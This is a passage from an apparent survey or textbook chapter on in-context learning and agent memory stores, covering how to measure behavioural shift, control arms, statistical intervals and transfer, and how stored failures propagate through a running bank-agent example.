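Retrieving several records creates another problem, because records that suit one task can interfere with the next. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to infer mathematical functions from examples, then gave them examples of a straight-line function followed by examples of a quadratic one. The more straight-line examples came first, the worse the models usually predicted the quadratic. Further quadratic examples reduced the error, but each helped less than the one before. How well the models recovered depended on the order of tasks in their training. Rød and colleagues warn against assuming the effect is the same size in large language models, but they cite a 2023 experiment by Coleman and colleagues with one such model, Vicuna-13B. It answered every question about a short story correctly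 when its context contained only that story, but only about 75% of questions correctly when its context contained eight stories. Removing the older stories helped, but summarising them didn't.

Whether a model can use a record also depends on the model. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) gave models playing six games a written account of the rules and some strategy. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, won less often in every game when it had this advice. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters won more often with it in most games.

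### Adding an ability or selecting one

A record can help even when the model's parameters already store everything in it. In another of their experiments, Hu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B write general hints for six sets of logic, planning and navigation tasks. The hints raised the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model by 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-72B gained less from its own hints, but its scores still rose on four of the six sets, by at most 0.03. The fourth condition is therefore about the model's answer and not about what its parameters store, since a model can store information and not use it until the context mentions it.

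Some researchers have argued that a context only selects among abilities the model already has, much as examples pick out a known concept in the account by Xie and colleagues. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) produced the best-known evidence for this view in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They gave 12 models, including GPT-3, prompts with 16 labelled examples from tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, and then replaced the labels with random ones. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 points. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered it more, by 3 to 16 points. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing what kind of text and answer the task involved. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, reached a similar conclusion through a proof about models whose training data is a mixture of tasks.

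Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated recognising a task from learning one. They tested recognition with random labels, as Min had, and learning by consistently replacing each real label with an arbitrary symbol, such as 7 for "positive". They reassigned the symbols for each prompt, so the model had to work out the assignment from the examples to answer correctly. Scores with random labels stayed about the same as models grew and saw more examples, while scores with arbitrary symbols rose. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well with the symbols as with the real labels. Min's result therefore applies mainly to small models and short prompts. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, later found that the two abilities compete during training.

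Even so, a model that assigns 7 to positive reviews could already recognize positive reviews before it saw the examples. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) tried to remove the help of prior knowledge by using artificial symbols in nine tasks from computer science, such as checking whether a string of ones and zeros has an even number of zeros, or whether a list of moves leads out of a maze. Under the paper's strict definition, a learner has learned a task only if its error stays below a limit on new inputs from any distribution, including distributions unlike that of the examples. The definition does not require the learner to store what it has seen, so a frozen model reading examples can meet it.

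The four models tested met the standard only partly. Accuracy usually peaked at 50 to 100 examples, far more than the handful people often put in a prompt. With enough examples, replacing the instructions with random words made little difference, which suggests that the models were getting the task from the examples. But accuracy dropped as the test inputs became less like the examples, and it dropped most when the prompt asked for step-by-step working. Accuracy also varied widely between closely related tasks, with a best average of 94% for finding a pattern in a string and 63% for the maze. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one.

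Although the tasks use artificial symbols, the methods for solving them are still familiar, since textbooks and programs contain many procedures for checking strings and mazes. A proponent of the selection view could say that the examples merely picked out one of these procedures. The models were also from 2024 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering).

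Filbry and colleagues tested reasoning models on material that could not have been in their training data. For each problem they generated a new world of imaginary proteins, with invented names for the types of protein, their properties and the available experiments, and random probabilities connecting them. The model had to identify a protein from the results of successive experiments. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact posterior probabilities and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When they could also run code, they came close to the correct probabilities even in worlds where no exact formula exists. The models took all the facts they needed from the context and applied Bayes' rule, which they had learned in training.

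This suggests separating the facts in a task from the method for using them. A context can certainly add facts. GPT-5-mini could not find out what two strangers had said to each other just by selecting among its existing abilities. The refund rule is also a new fact, which the model can apply using a method it already has. Whether a context can add a method is much less clear. Niu et al. (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, describe in-context learning as more than memorising the training text but less than running an independent symbolic algorithm.

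One difficulty with the selection view is that it can be made to fit any result. According to the theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), training gives a model a family of procedures and the prompt "selects or instantiates one of them". If one of those procedures is working out new rules from examples, then even a model that learns a wholly new rule from its context has only selected a procedure it already had. Pan and colleagues concede that the learning in their own experiment might likewise be an advanced form of recognition. To test the view, its supporters would have to say in advance which procedures a given model has, and name a task that none of them covers.

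## How to measure a change in behaviour across many tasks

Suppose the bank's agent completes 45% of its tasks without a store and 55% with one. The agent might have changed how it handles nearly every task, doing better on some and worse on others, or it might have changed on only one task in ten. It might have improved only on requests it had met before. A single score can't distinguish these cases, so an evaluation has to measure separately whether the outputs changed, whether they improved, whether the improvement extends to held-out tasks (tasks whose solutions were never in the training data or the store), and whether it remains after the records are removed.

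### Behavioural shift

Write p₀(y | x) for the system's output distribution on task x before any experience, and p_t(y | x) for its distribution after t tasks. The total variation distance between them is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

TV(x) = ½ Σ_y |p_t(y | x) − p₀(y | x)|

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outputs in common. In the refund case, the probability of filing both forms rises from 0.05 to 0.85, and the probability of doing anything else falls from 0.95 to 0.15. If we treat "anything else" as one output, the distance is ½ × (0.80 + 0.80) = 0.80. Behavioural shift is the average of this distance over the task distribution, E[TV(x)]. The same measure applies to a store, where p_t is p_θ(y | x, R(x, M_t)), and to fine-tuning, where p_t is p_θ'(y | x).

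The behavioural shift can be large while average success stays the same. Suppose half the bank's requests are for refunds and half are for new cards. The store raises success on refunds from 0.2 to 0.8, but the retriever also returns refund rules for card requests, and success on those falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Average success is 0.5 before and after, while the shift is at least 0.6. Average success can't rise by more than the shift, because no set of outputs, including the correct ones, can gain more probability than the total variation distance. A 10-point rise therefore requires a shift of at least 0.10.

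*RoutePrism* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to this pattern. The researchers gave a memory system the same records about each user in two orders, one the reverse of the other. The system kept only the last three records it received, so the two resulting stores held mostly different records. On 63 questions about 29 users, the two stores often led the model to different answers, but average accuracy differed by only 3 percentage points. The data are reasonably compatible with a true difference between −18 and 24 points (the 95% interval), so the experiment may have missed a real difference in accuracy.

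An early step in a process can also change without affecting the final answer. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) gave six copies of a model one passage each, only two of which contained evidence for the question. A separate program learned from feedback which peers each copy should consult. With statistics saved from 40 earlier questions, the share of choices in which copies of Qwen3-32B consulted another evidence holder rose by 4.9 percentage points. Their final-answer score changed by −1.3 points (interval −3.2 to 0.6).

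Before calculating a shift, the evaluator must decide which outputs count as different. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* that two sentences can recommend the same treatment in different words and have different probabilities. The bank might group outputs by which forms the agent filed and ignore the wording of its messages. Merging outputs can reduce the total variation distance but never increase it, so a measured shift means little unless the evaluator states the grouping.

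### The noise floor

Evaluators usually estimate these distributions by running the system several times, but two samples from an unchanged system also differ. If an agent files both forms half the time, and the bank runs it ten times in January and ten times in June, the estimated distance will average about 0.18 even if nothing has changed. With 100 runs each time, the average is still about 0.06. If the bank treated every differently worded reply as a separate output, the estimate could be close to 1 even for an agent that had not changed.

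A permutation test checks whether an observed distance is larger than this noise would produce. Suppose the agent files both forms in 1 of 10 runs before it has a store and in 7 of 10 afterwards, an estimated distance of 0.6. If the store had no effect, the labels "before" and "after" would be arbitrary. The test therefore pools the 20 outputs, deals them at random into two groups of ten, and measures the distance between the groups. About 2% of all possible deals give a distance of at least 0.6, so the p-value is 0.02. When there are too many possible deals to check, a computer samples them and calculates

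p = (1 + number of deals with at least the observed distance) / (1 + number of deals sampled)

To measure a change across many tasks, the evaluator shuffles the labels within each task and compares the average distance over all tasks before and after shuffling. Shuffling between tasks would mix differences in subject matter with the effect of the store.

Rauba and colleagues use a version of the test for free text. They convert each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compare the similarities within one group with the similarities between the groups. The test can detect only differences that affect those similarities. In the bank example, "file the second form" and "do not file the second form" might get similar numbers despite being opposite instructions. A large p-value doesn't show that behaviour stayed the same, because the sample may have been too small to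 detect a change.

*RoutePrism* instead subtracts the noise by measuring how often answers from the two stores disagree, then subtracting how often repeated answers from the same store disagree. With independent answers, the expected result for one question is ½ Σ_y (p(y) − q(y))², where p and q are the output distributions with the two stores. This is zero if p and q are identical and never exceeds the total variation distance between them. In the experiment where the system kept three records, the average was 0.49 (interval 0.38 to 0.60), so the estimated behavioural shift was at least 0.49.

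Repeating identical calls can underestimate noise, because some noise appears only when the evaluator varies details that shouldn't matter. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 1,157 pairs of a stored web page and a question. Repeated calls within a session always gave the same result, but moving the stored page to a different position in the context changed 10% of their verdicts on whether the page had helped, hurt or made no difference.

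Scores are noisier for agents that take many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at real software problems. An agent's single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, so a store of past experience that appears to add 2 or 3 points may have added nothing.

### What to compare the store with

Even a change well above the noise floor has several possible causes. Evaluators separate them by running the same tasks under different conditions, called arms.

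| Arm | What the agent has | Explanation that the arm can rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No store | The task alone | The agent would have done as well without records |
| Fixed prompt | The same text for every task, as long as the records | Any text of that length would have helped |
| Shuffled records | Records retrieved for other tasks | Any records from this kind of work would have helped |
| Real records | The records retrieved for this task | None by itself: the other arms are compared with it |
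| Records withheld | No records, after the system has built its store | Something other than the records carries the improvement |
| Fine-tuning | New weights trained on the same experience | Storing and training differ only because they used different data |

The fixed prompt can be neutral filler, which tests the effect of length, or general advice, such as "check the policy before filing anything". Advice is harder to beat, and a store that does no better than one good paragraph of advice may not be worth maintaining.

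*VibeMemBench* (2026) shows why a control of this kind matters. It tests coding agents on 111 tasks with no record, a record of useful earlier work, or an irrelevant passage of everyday sentences. The useful record reduced deepseek-v4-pro's average number of steps per task by 2.7, and the irrelevant passage reduced it by 3.2. For glm-5, the reductions were 10.9 and 7.8 steps. Much of the change in behaviour therefore occurred without any relevant experience.

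The useful records raised the share of solved tasks for four of five models, by 1.1 to 4.5 points, but every interval included zero. When four existing memory systems had to find and supply the records, 11 of 12 combinations of model and system did no better than no memory. The only interval that excluded zero was for a loss of 5.5 points, and with 12 comparisons, one such result could easily occur by chance. The benchmark includes only tasks for which a record helped a reference model. Chance can make a useless record look helpful, so the benefit was then measured on other models.

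Shuffling the records keeps their style and typical length but breaks their connection to the task. If an agent does better with the real records than with shuffled ones, the match between record and task matters. Part of the gap may arise because the shuffled records mislead the agent, and comparing the shuffled arm with the no-store arm shows how much.

A shuffle can also leave some records where they belong. Chu and colleagues reassigned each copy's saved statistics among its peers, but about a third of the statistics about evidence holders were still attached to an evidence holder. The shuffled arm therefore kept some useful information.

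A stricter control changes one record at a time. *RoutePrism* identified cases where reordering had pushed out the only record that supported the correct answer. It tested a store that kept one record from each group of similar ones, and held prompt length constant. Accuracy was 88% with the supporting record, 21% without it, and 88% again when it was put back. Adding an unhelpful record from the same user instead gave only 28%, so the improvement came from the content of the supporting record and not just from the extra text.

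For a frozen model, withholding the records should return performance to the no-store level, as Xu and colleagues point out. The arm is still worth running, because an agent may have other lasting state, such as a trained retriever or new standing instructions. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, measure this directly in simulated trading tasks, using two differences in score:

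gain from experience = score with the store − score of a baseline that never stored anything

effect of the store = score with the store − score of the same system with the store switched off

One method, which stored the agent's written reflections, showed a gain of about 0.17 on held-out tasks, but switching the store off lowered the score by only 0.015. Since the model was frozen, most of the gain must have come from another part of the system or from chance.

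The training data and the stored records must come from the same experience, and the evaluator should test the fine-tuned model without the records. If the training data also includes corrections that were never in the store, a higher score for the fine-tuned model can't show that weights are a better place to keep experience.

### Separating the records from the machinery

An agent with a memory system may beat an agent without one because of its records, because the software that handles them adds a useful planning step, or because the two work well together.

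*Memory Transplants for LLM Agents* varies the memory software and the records independently as agents move from coding problems to maths. Its core is a two-by-two factorial design, which tests every combination of two choices. Suppose an agent solves 50% of maths problems with simple software and no records, and 52% when the software holds records from coding. With more elaborate software, it solves 51% without records and 59% with them. The records add 2 percentage points under the simple software and 8 under the elaborate software, so 6 of the 9 points between the first and last figures depend on having both the records and the elaborate software. Someone who compared only those two figures might credit all 9 points to coding experience.

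The study compared seven transplant conditions and five memory systems on two models. In one regime the agents could only retrieve from a fixed store, and in the other they kept learning as they worked. Records moved from coding into a fixed store gave little benefit over no memory, and whether the software transferred well depended on the memory system. The largest gains were 15 points for the weaker model and 7 for the stronger. These are the best results from many combinations, so they probably overstate what a typical system would achieve.

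Tablan and colleagues exchanged memory stores, which changed the records but kept the memory software the same. Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, tested every combination of three storage formats and three search methods, so they could tell that search mattered more than storage format.

*Which Memory Operation Drives Recovery?* divides memory further into retrieving records, writing them and managing the store. Each operation can adapt during use or keep fixed settings. The study compares no memory, memory with fixed settings, adaptation of all three operations, and three variants that isolate one operation each. Each of these six conditions ran with ten random seeds (starting values for the random choices), with 979 episodes per run.

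While the agents worked on code, memory raised accuracy from 39% to between 54% and 61%, and adapting how the store was managed helped most. After the switch to maths, all six conditions soon reached similar accuracy, including the one without memory, so the recovery mostly reflected the maths ability the model already had. If the study had left out the condition without memory, readers could easily have taken the recovery as evidence that the agents had adapted through their stores.

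A complete factorial design for three operations, each switched on or off, needs eight conditions with memory, and this study has five. It can compare those five, but it can't isolate every way two operations might help or hinder each other.

### A worked example with 200 tasks

If the bank tested the agent on 200 tasks, the rise in its success rate from 45% to 55% would mean that it solved 90 tasks without the store and 110 with it. Because the agent attempted the same tasks both times, the bank can pair the results by task, which removes the variation caused by differences in task difficulty. Treating the results as if they came from two unrelated groups of tasks would leave that variation in and give a 95% interval of about 0 to 20 points for the gain.

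The store turned 34 failures into successes and 14 successes into failures. The other 152 tasks had the same outcome in both arms. With g tasks gained, l lost and n tested, the change and its approximate 95% interval are

(g − l)/n ± 1.96 × √(g + l − (g − l)²/n) / n

This gives a gain of 10 points, with an interval of about 3 to 17. The agent had already encountered half of the tasks while building its store, and the other half were held out.

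| Tasks | Number | Gained | Lost | Change in success | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 200 | 34 | 14 | 10 points | 3 to 17 |
| Repeated | 100 | 27 | 9 | 18 points | 7 to 29 |
| Held out | 100 | 7 | 5 | 2 points | −5 to 9 |

The results from this task bank show that the store helps when a task recurs. They don't establish whether it helps with new tasks, because the data are consistent with both no gain and a true gain of 5 points. If gains and losses continued at the same rates, the bank would need about 1,150 held-out tasks for the interval around a 2-point gain to exclude zero. The results do show that the store helped more on repeated tasks than on new ones, because the interval around the 16-point difference between the two gains, about 3 to 29 points, excludes zero.

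Some of the 48 tasks whose outcome changed would have changed even if the bank had run the agent twice without a store, so the count doesn't measure the behavioural shift. Chance changes go in both directions and tend to cancel in the net gain, but they inflate both the 34 gains and the 14 losses. To estimate the shift, the bank has to run each task several times with the store and several times without it.

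Those repeated runs don't count as new tasks. If the bank ran each task four times and treated the 800 results as independent, it could halve the width of the interval without learning anything about other tasks. The usual remedy is to resample whole tasks. A computer draws 200 tasks at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keeps each task's results together. It calculates the gain, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the gains as the interval. *VibeMemBench* resamples its 111 tasks 10,000 times, keeping each task's four runs together.

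The label "held out" also needs checking, because a question can be new to the system even when its answer is already in the stored records. Yang and colleagues wrote each record without access to later questions, so that nobody could deliberately include the answers. Even so, a record helped more with questions whose answers it happened to contain than with comparable questions, by 0.33 on a scale where a correct answer scores 1. The experiment measures recall, and a high score would not show that an agent can handle tasks its records don't answer.

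The store must also stay fixed during testing, or earlier held-out tasks become experience for later ones. Lin and colleagues test with a read-only copy of the store on two kinds of held-out task. The first has new market data and settings. The second also changes how information appears or how rival traders behave. One method, SkillOpt, scored 0.76 above the baseline on the first kind and 0.27 below it on the second, so an evaluator who used only the first kind would have concluded that its lessons generalised.

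### One store is one random draw

Resampling tasks shows how the gain might vary with other tasks, but only for the store the bank happened to build. If the agent handles an early refund differently, it writes a different record, which affects its later work and later records. Another run could therefore produce a quite different store from the same requests.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, ran two memory systems three times each on web-browsing tasks. In 17 of 24 cases, results varied more between runs with memory than without it. On one set of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 points with a system called ReasoningBank. Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, but we would expect this increase if chance differences early in a run accumulate in the memory store.

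Suppose the 10-point gain varies with a standard deviation of 3 points across rebuilds of the bank's store. Including this variation widens the interval from about 3 to 17 to about 1 to 19. Averaging over four independently built stores would bring it back to roughly 3 to 17. Four runs with the same store would not do this, because they would all share its contents.

Chu and colleagues therefore treat a whole run as the unit of replication. Each of the 12 runs per condition produced 240 final answers, but they calculated their intervals from the 12 differences between paired runs, since even thousands of answers can't make up for having built only a few stores.

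The order of tasks can also change the measured effect. One benchmark that Ye and colleagues used normally puts easier tasks first, so an agent can collect successful examples before it reaches the hard ones. ReasoningBank raised success by 1.5 points in that order, which could be chance, but lowered it by 4.5 points when the tasks were shuffled. The shuffled result is more relevant to deployment, where an agent can't count on getting easy requests first.

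When Ye and colleagues read the records, they found advice that the agent could not follow, such as using programming interfaces when it had only a web browser. Clearer instructions and more feedback for the system that writes the records removed 31% of the performance loss in the shuffled orders, which leaves most of the effect of order unexplained.

The order in which records arrive can affect results even when the records are identical. In *RoutePrism*, one system kept only the last record to arrive from each group of similar ones. Reversing the order produced a store that shared almost no records with the original and changed accuracy by 44 points. This design is unusually sensitive to order, but many systems with limited space also have to discard records, so an evaluator should build several stores from different random orders and report how much the results vary.

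### Forward and backward transfer

Order also matters when an agent moves from one kind of work to another. Forward transfer is the effect of earlier experience on later tasks, and backward transfer is the effect of later experience on earlier tasks. Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, define them for a frozen model that starts with an empty store, written ∅, and works on tasks of type A and then type B:

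forward transfer = Acc_B(∅ → A → B) − Acc_B(∅ → B)

backward transfer = Acc_A(∅ → A → B) − Acc_A(∅ → A)

Acc_B is accuracy on held-out tasks of type B after the experience in brackets. Negative forward transfer means experience of A made experience of B less useful. Negative backward transfer is forgetting. It can happen even if the store still holds every old record, because newer records may displace old ones in the search results.

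In one test, a simulated household robot first practised putting objects in places, then putting clean objects in places. When the store held complete transcripts, accuracy on the second job was 80.5% after practising that job alone and 71.0% after practising both, a forward transfer of −9.5 points. When the store held general lessons that a model had drawn from the transcripts, accuracy was 65.5% after practising the second job alone and 72.0% after practising both, a forward transfer of +6.5 points.

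The signs of the forward transfer scores make lessons look much better than transcripts, but the final accuracies were almost equal. Transcripts scored lower on forward transfer largely because they worked so well when they all came from the right job. A transfer score measures the effect of experience from other jobs, so it can't show by itself which store would work best for a bank.

Hu and colleagues also split the held-out tasks into 54 that the robot had solved without memory and 46 that it had failed. With transcripts, practising the easier job first raised accuracy by 4.6 points on the 54 and lowered it by 26.1 points on the 46. Weighted by the number of tasks, these changes average to the overall −9.5 points.

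A split like this can mislead if each group is compared only with its original result. A task the robot solves half the time may end up in the "solved" group by luck, and the next attempt will fail half the time even if nothing has changed. Hu and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing two stores on the same groups, so the luck affects both.

For longer sequences, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) uses a table of accuracies that applies to prompts, stores and weight updates alike. Write R_{i,j} for accuracy on held-out tasks of type j after stage i, with i = 0 before any experience. For K stages,

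forward transfer = (1/(K − 1)) × Σ_{k=2}^{K} (R_{k−1,k} − R_{0,k})

backward transfer = (1/(K − 1)) × Σ_{k=1}^{K−1} (R_{K,k} − R_{k,k})

Suppose the bank's agent works on refunds, then cards, then loans, with these results:

| After | Refunds | Cards | Loans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No experience | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Refunds | 60% | 34% | 20% |
| Cards | 55% | 50% | 26% |
| Loans | 52% | 48% | 45% |

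The agent's accuracy on cards rose from 30% to 34% before it had worked on any cards, and its accuracy on loans rose from 20% to 26% before it had worked on any loans. Forward transfer is the average of these gains, 5 points. By the end, accuracy had fallen from 60% to 52% on refunds and from 50% to 48% on cards, so backward transfer, the average of these changes, is −5 points.

The two definitions of forward transfer measure performance at different times. The formula for K stages uses the agent's performance before it has any experience of the new work, while Hu and colleagues test the agent afterwards. Experience with refunds might help an agent on its first day with cards but hurt its performance after a month, if refund records keep appearing in its searches.

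## Records of failure: being shown a mistake and being trained away from it

When the back office rejects the $800 refund, the bank can train the model with a penalty for filing only the ordinary form, or it can store a record of the attempt for the agent to read before the next refund. The penalty lowers the probability of the failed action because the update rule includes the sign of the reward. Conditioning has no equivalent rule, so a model trained to continue text may read the record of an agent filing only the ordinary form and do the same thing again.

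### One failure, two directions

Suppose a model has two possible actions, A and B, and gives each a probability of 50%. It computes these probabilities from two scores called logits, z_A and z_B, which both start at 0:

p(A) = e^(z_A) / (e^(z_A) + e^(z_B))

The model tries A, fails and receives a reward r of −1. The simplest reward-based method, a policy-gradient step, is

θ ← θ + η r ∇log p_θ(A)

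In this example, the two logits are the parameters and the step size η is 1. The derivative of log p(A) is 1 − p(A) = 0.5 with respect to z_A and −p(B) = −0.5 with respect to z_B. Multiplying by the reward reverses both signs, so z_A falls to −0.5 and z_B rises to 0.5. The probability of A is now 1/(1 + e), or about 27%.

Instead of changing the parameters, we can put a record of the attempt in the context. If the record makes A three times as likely relative to B, the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, and the probability of A rises from 50% to 75%. If the record clearly says that the attempt failed, it could make A a third as likely relative to B, which would lower the probability of A to 25%. The outcome depends on how the model interprets the record, which depends on its earlier training.

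The reward-based rule does not guarantee that training lowers p(A). A small enough step on this one example always does, but training usually combines many examples, and the others can outweigh it. The step also has little effect when the model is confident. If the probability of filing the ordinary form alone starts at 95%, the same calculation lowers it only to 94.5%. For the step to lower p(A), the failure must also count as negative. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) gives a common version of the formula that subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward, from r. Without a baseline, if success scores 1 and failure scores 0, a failure causes no update.

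Supervised fine-tuning uses no rewards, so it raises the probability of every output in its training data, whether or not the output succeeded. One supervised step on the failed attempt, with the same step size, would raise the probability of A from 50% to 73%. A bank that fine-tuned its model on unfiltered logs would therefore train it to repeat the failures in them.

### Why an agent's own actions are poor evidence

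*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a puzzle to explain why a model that predicts text can be misled by its own output. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows which box holds the prize and always opens it, so the expert's choice reveals where the prize is. The model then plays without this information. It picks a box at random, treats the choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is 50%.

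To avoid this, the model has to treat its own action as an intervention, written do(a). It still learns from what was in the box, but not from its choice of that box.

A second example from the paper involves five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model imitating this expert, with no idea which arm is best, starts with a 20% chance of pulling any given arm. Suppose it pulls arm 1 and wins nothing. The likelihood ratio for arm 1 being the best, compared with any other single arm, is

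(0.6 / 0.1) × (0.25 / 0.75) = 6 × 1/3 = 2

The loss divides the odds by three, but the model also multiplies them by six because it mistakes its own pull for an expert's. Its chance of pulling arm 1 again therefore rises from 20% to about 27%, despite the loss. If the model instead treats the pull as an intervention, it doesn't apply the factor of six, and the chance falls to about 14%. In one of the paper's simulated runs, the model that treated its own actions as evidence pulled the same poor arm in 19 of 20 rounds, though the arm paid out only 5 times.

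The two factors also suggest when a record of failure will help. One loss on a slot machine is weak evidence, since even the best arm loses a quarter of the time. A rejection from the back office is much stronger evidence about whether the refund needed a second form, so its factor could easily outweigh the other one. Ortega and colleagues add that the problem disappears when the model's input includes everything the expert knew. If the refund policy is in the input, the choice of form gives no further information about the policy.

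They also point out that if a model's own text goes into the next training set as ordinary data, the model will learn to be more confident in its existing biases.

### Models that read their own errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond to their own mistakes. The researchers gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier error couldn't lower the score just by carrying over.

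Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the history was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to training models to produce likely continuations, which makes a model tend to continue a transcript full of wrong sums with another wrong sum. The transcripts had no labels marking the wrong answers.

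The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This might be because reinforcement learning had trained them to succeed at a task instead of continuing a text, or because the software removed their earlier reasoning from the history. Their reasoning also didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Ignoring its history protects a model from its old errors but also prevents it from learning from them, so this result doesn't show that reasoning models make good use of failures.

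Deleting older turns helped the other models, though the task suited this remedy because the model needed only the latest total. Asking models to check their previous answers gave mixed results, since the checks used up space in the context and contained errors of their own. Sinha and colleagues also read failed attempts from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning. This estimate is rough because it is often unclear which step in a real task was the mistake.

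Schmied and colleagues had Gemma 2 models choose among ten buttons, with every earlier choice and its reward listed in the context. The researchers varied how many times the history repeated one button. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even if that button had given low rewards. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time and tended to choose the button that had given the highest rewards so far.

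Fine-tuning on rewards reduced the model's habit of choosing the button that appeared most often in its history. With up to ten repetitions in the history, the share of these choices fell from 70% to 35%, though it stayed high when there were many more repetitions. As in the two-action example, but now in a real model, repetition in the context made a poor action more likely and a reward-based update made it less likely.

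### Errors that spread through a store

A store of past records can carry a mistake from one task to the next. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied one agent that answered questions about hospital records, one that planned a car's path and one that classified attacks on a network. All three ran mainly on GPT-4o-mini and used retrieved records of past tasks as examples of how to do the new one. The more the new task resembled the task in the retrieved record, the more the agent's output resembled the old output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following.

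That correlation is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks usually have similar answers. In a more convincing test with the driving agent, the researchers kept the same retrieved records but replaced the agent's stored outputs with correct ones. Performance improved immediately, and for an agent that stored every attempt, the gap between the two versions grew as it handled more tasks. Errors in its records were evidently affecting new attempts, which the agent then stored too.

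| What the agent added to its store | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (a fixed set of examples) | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every attempt was worse than storing none for all three agents, though the difference on network attacks was negligible. The strict filter worked best for all three, but it requires correct answers, which a bank would often have to get from its staff. It also discards the failures, so the agent doesn't copy them, but it doesn't learn from them either.

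The quality of the check mattered just as much when Xiong and colleagues deleted records that had repeatedly led to poor results. With the strict check, deletion raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%. With the language model as judge, it lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the model's judgments sometimes led to useful records being deleted.

### Stored attempts, stored rules and fresh rules

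Filtering is one common response to errors in raw records. Another, according to the survey *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), is to draw general lessons from many records. A general lesson is shorter than a transcript and may apply to more tasks, but if it is wrong, it can also cause errors in more tasks.

Wang and colleagues compared these options on household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld), purchases in a simulated online shop (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). They tested Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B on each benchmark, for nine combinations in all. In each of ten rounds, the agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its store, then took a test on held-out tasks with the store frozen. They ran every combination three times.

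One agent stored its attempts with their outcomes, one stored rules that a model had inferred from attempts, and one stored both. The fourth agent stored only attempts and outcomes. For each task, a selector chose whether this agent would extract patterns or plans from successes, write warnings from failures, or read the old attempts directly, based on how well each option had worked on similar tasks. The agent discarded any guidance it had written after the task was over. The comparison also included ExpeL, an earlier method that stores rules, and an agent without memory.

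| Agent | Average of all nine | Household, Llama | Household, Qwen | Household, Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 40.6% | 29.3% | 70.4% | 72.7% |
| ExpeL | 45.0% | 7.2% | 88.0% | 96.7% |
| Stored attempts | 53.5% | 41.6% | 84.4% | 96.0% |
| Stored rules | 49.0% | 42.7% | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Both | 49.3% | 33.3% | 81.9% | 95.3% |
| Fresh rules, then discarded | 59.9% | 54.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% |

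With Llama, ExpeL's stored rules reduced success on household tasks from 29.3% to 7.2%, but they raised Qwen's success by 17.6 points and Gemma's by 24. ExpeL did worse than no memory in three of the nine combinations, while the simpler store of rules did better than no memory in all nine. But stored rules did worse than stored attempts in seven of the nine, and adding them to stored attempts lowered the average.

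The fresh-rules agent differs from the others in several ways, including its selector, so discarding rules can't explain its whole lead. A closer comparison used two versions of that agent that both wrote guidance for the current task, but only one kept it for later tasks. Keeping the guidance lowered Llama's success rate from 54.7% to 26.7% on household tasks and from 46.3% to 34.0% on shopping tasks. Qwen's rate fell by 3.3 and 6.7 points, respectively.

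Wang and colleagues suggest that errors recur because a mistaken rule leads to a flawed attempt, the agent stores the attempt, and a model later infers the same mistake from it. Consistent with this, rules associated with failure tended to come from attempts made while the agent was reading other such rules. But hard tasks could produce the same pattern without any rule causing another, and the researchers don't claim to have shown causation.

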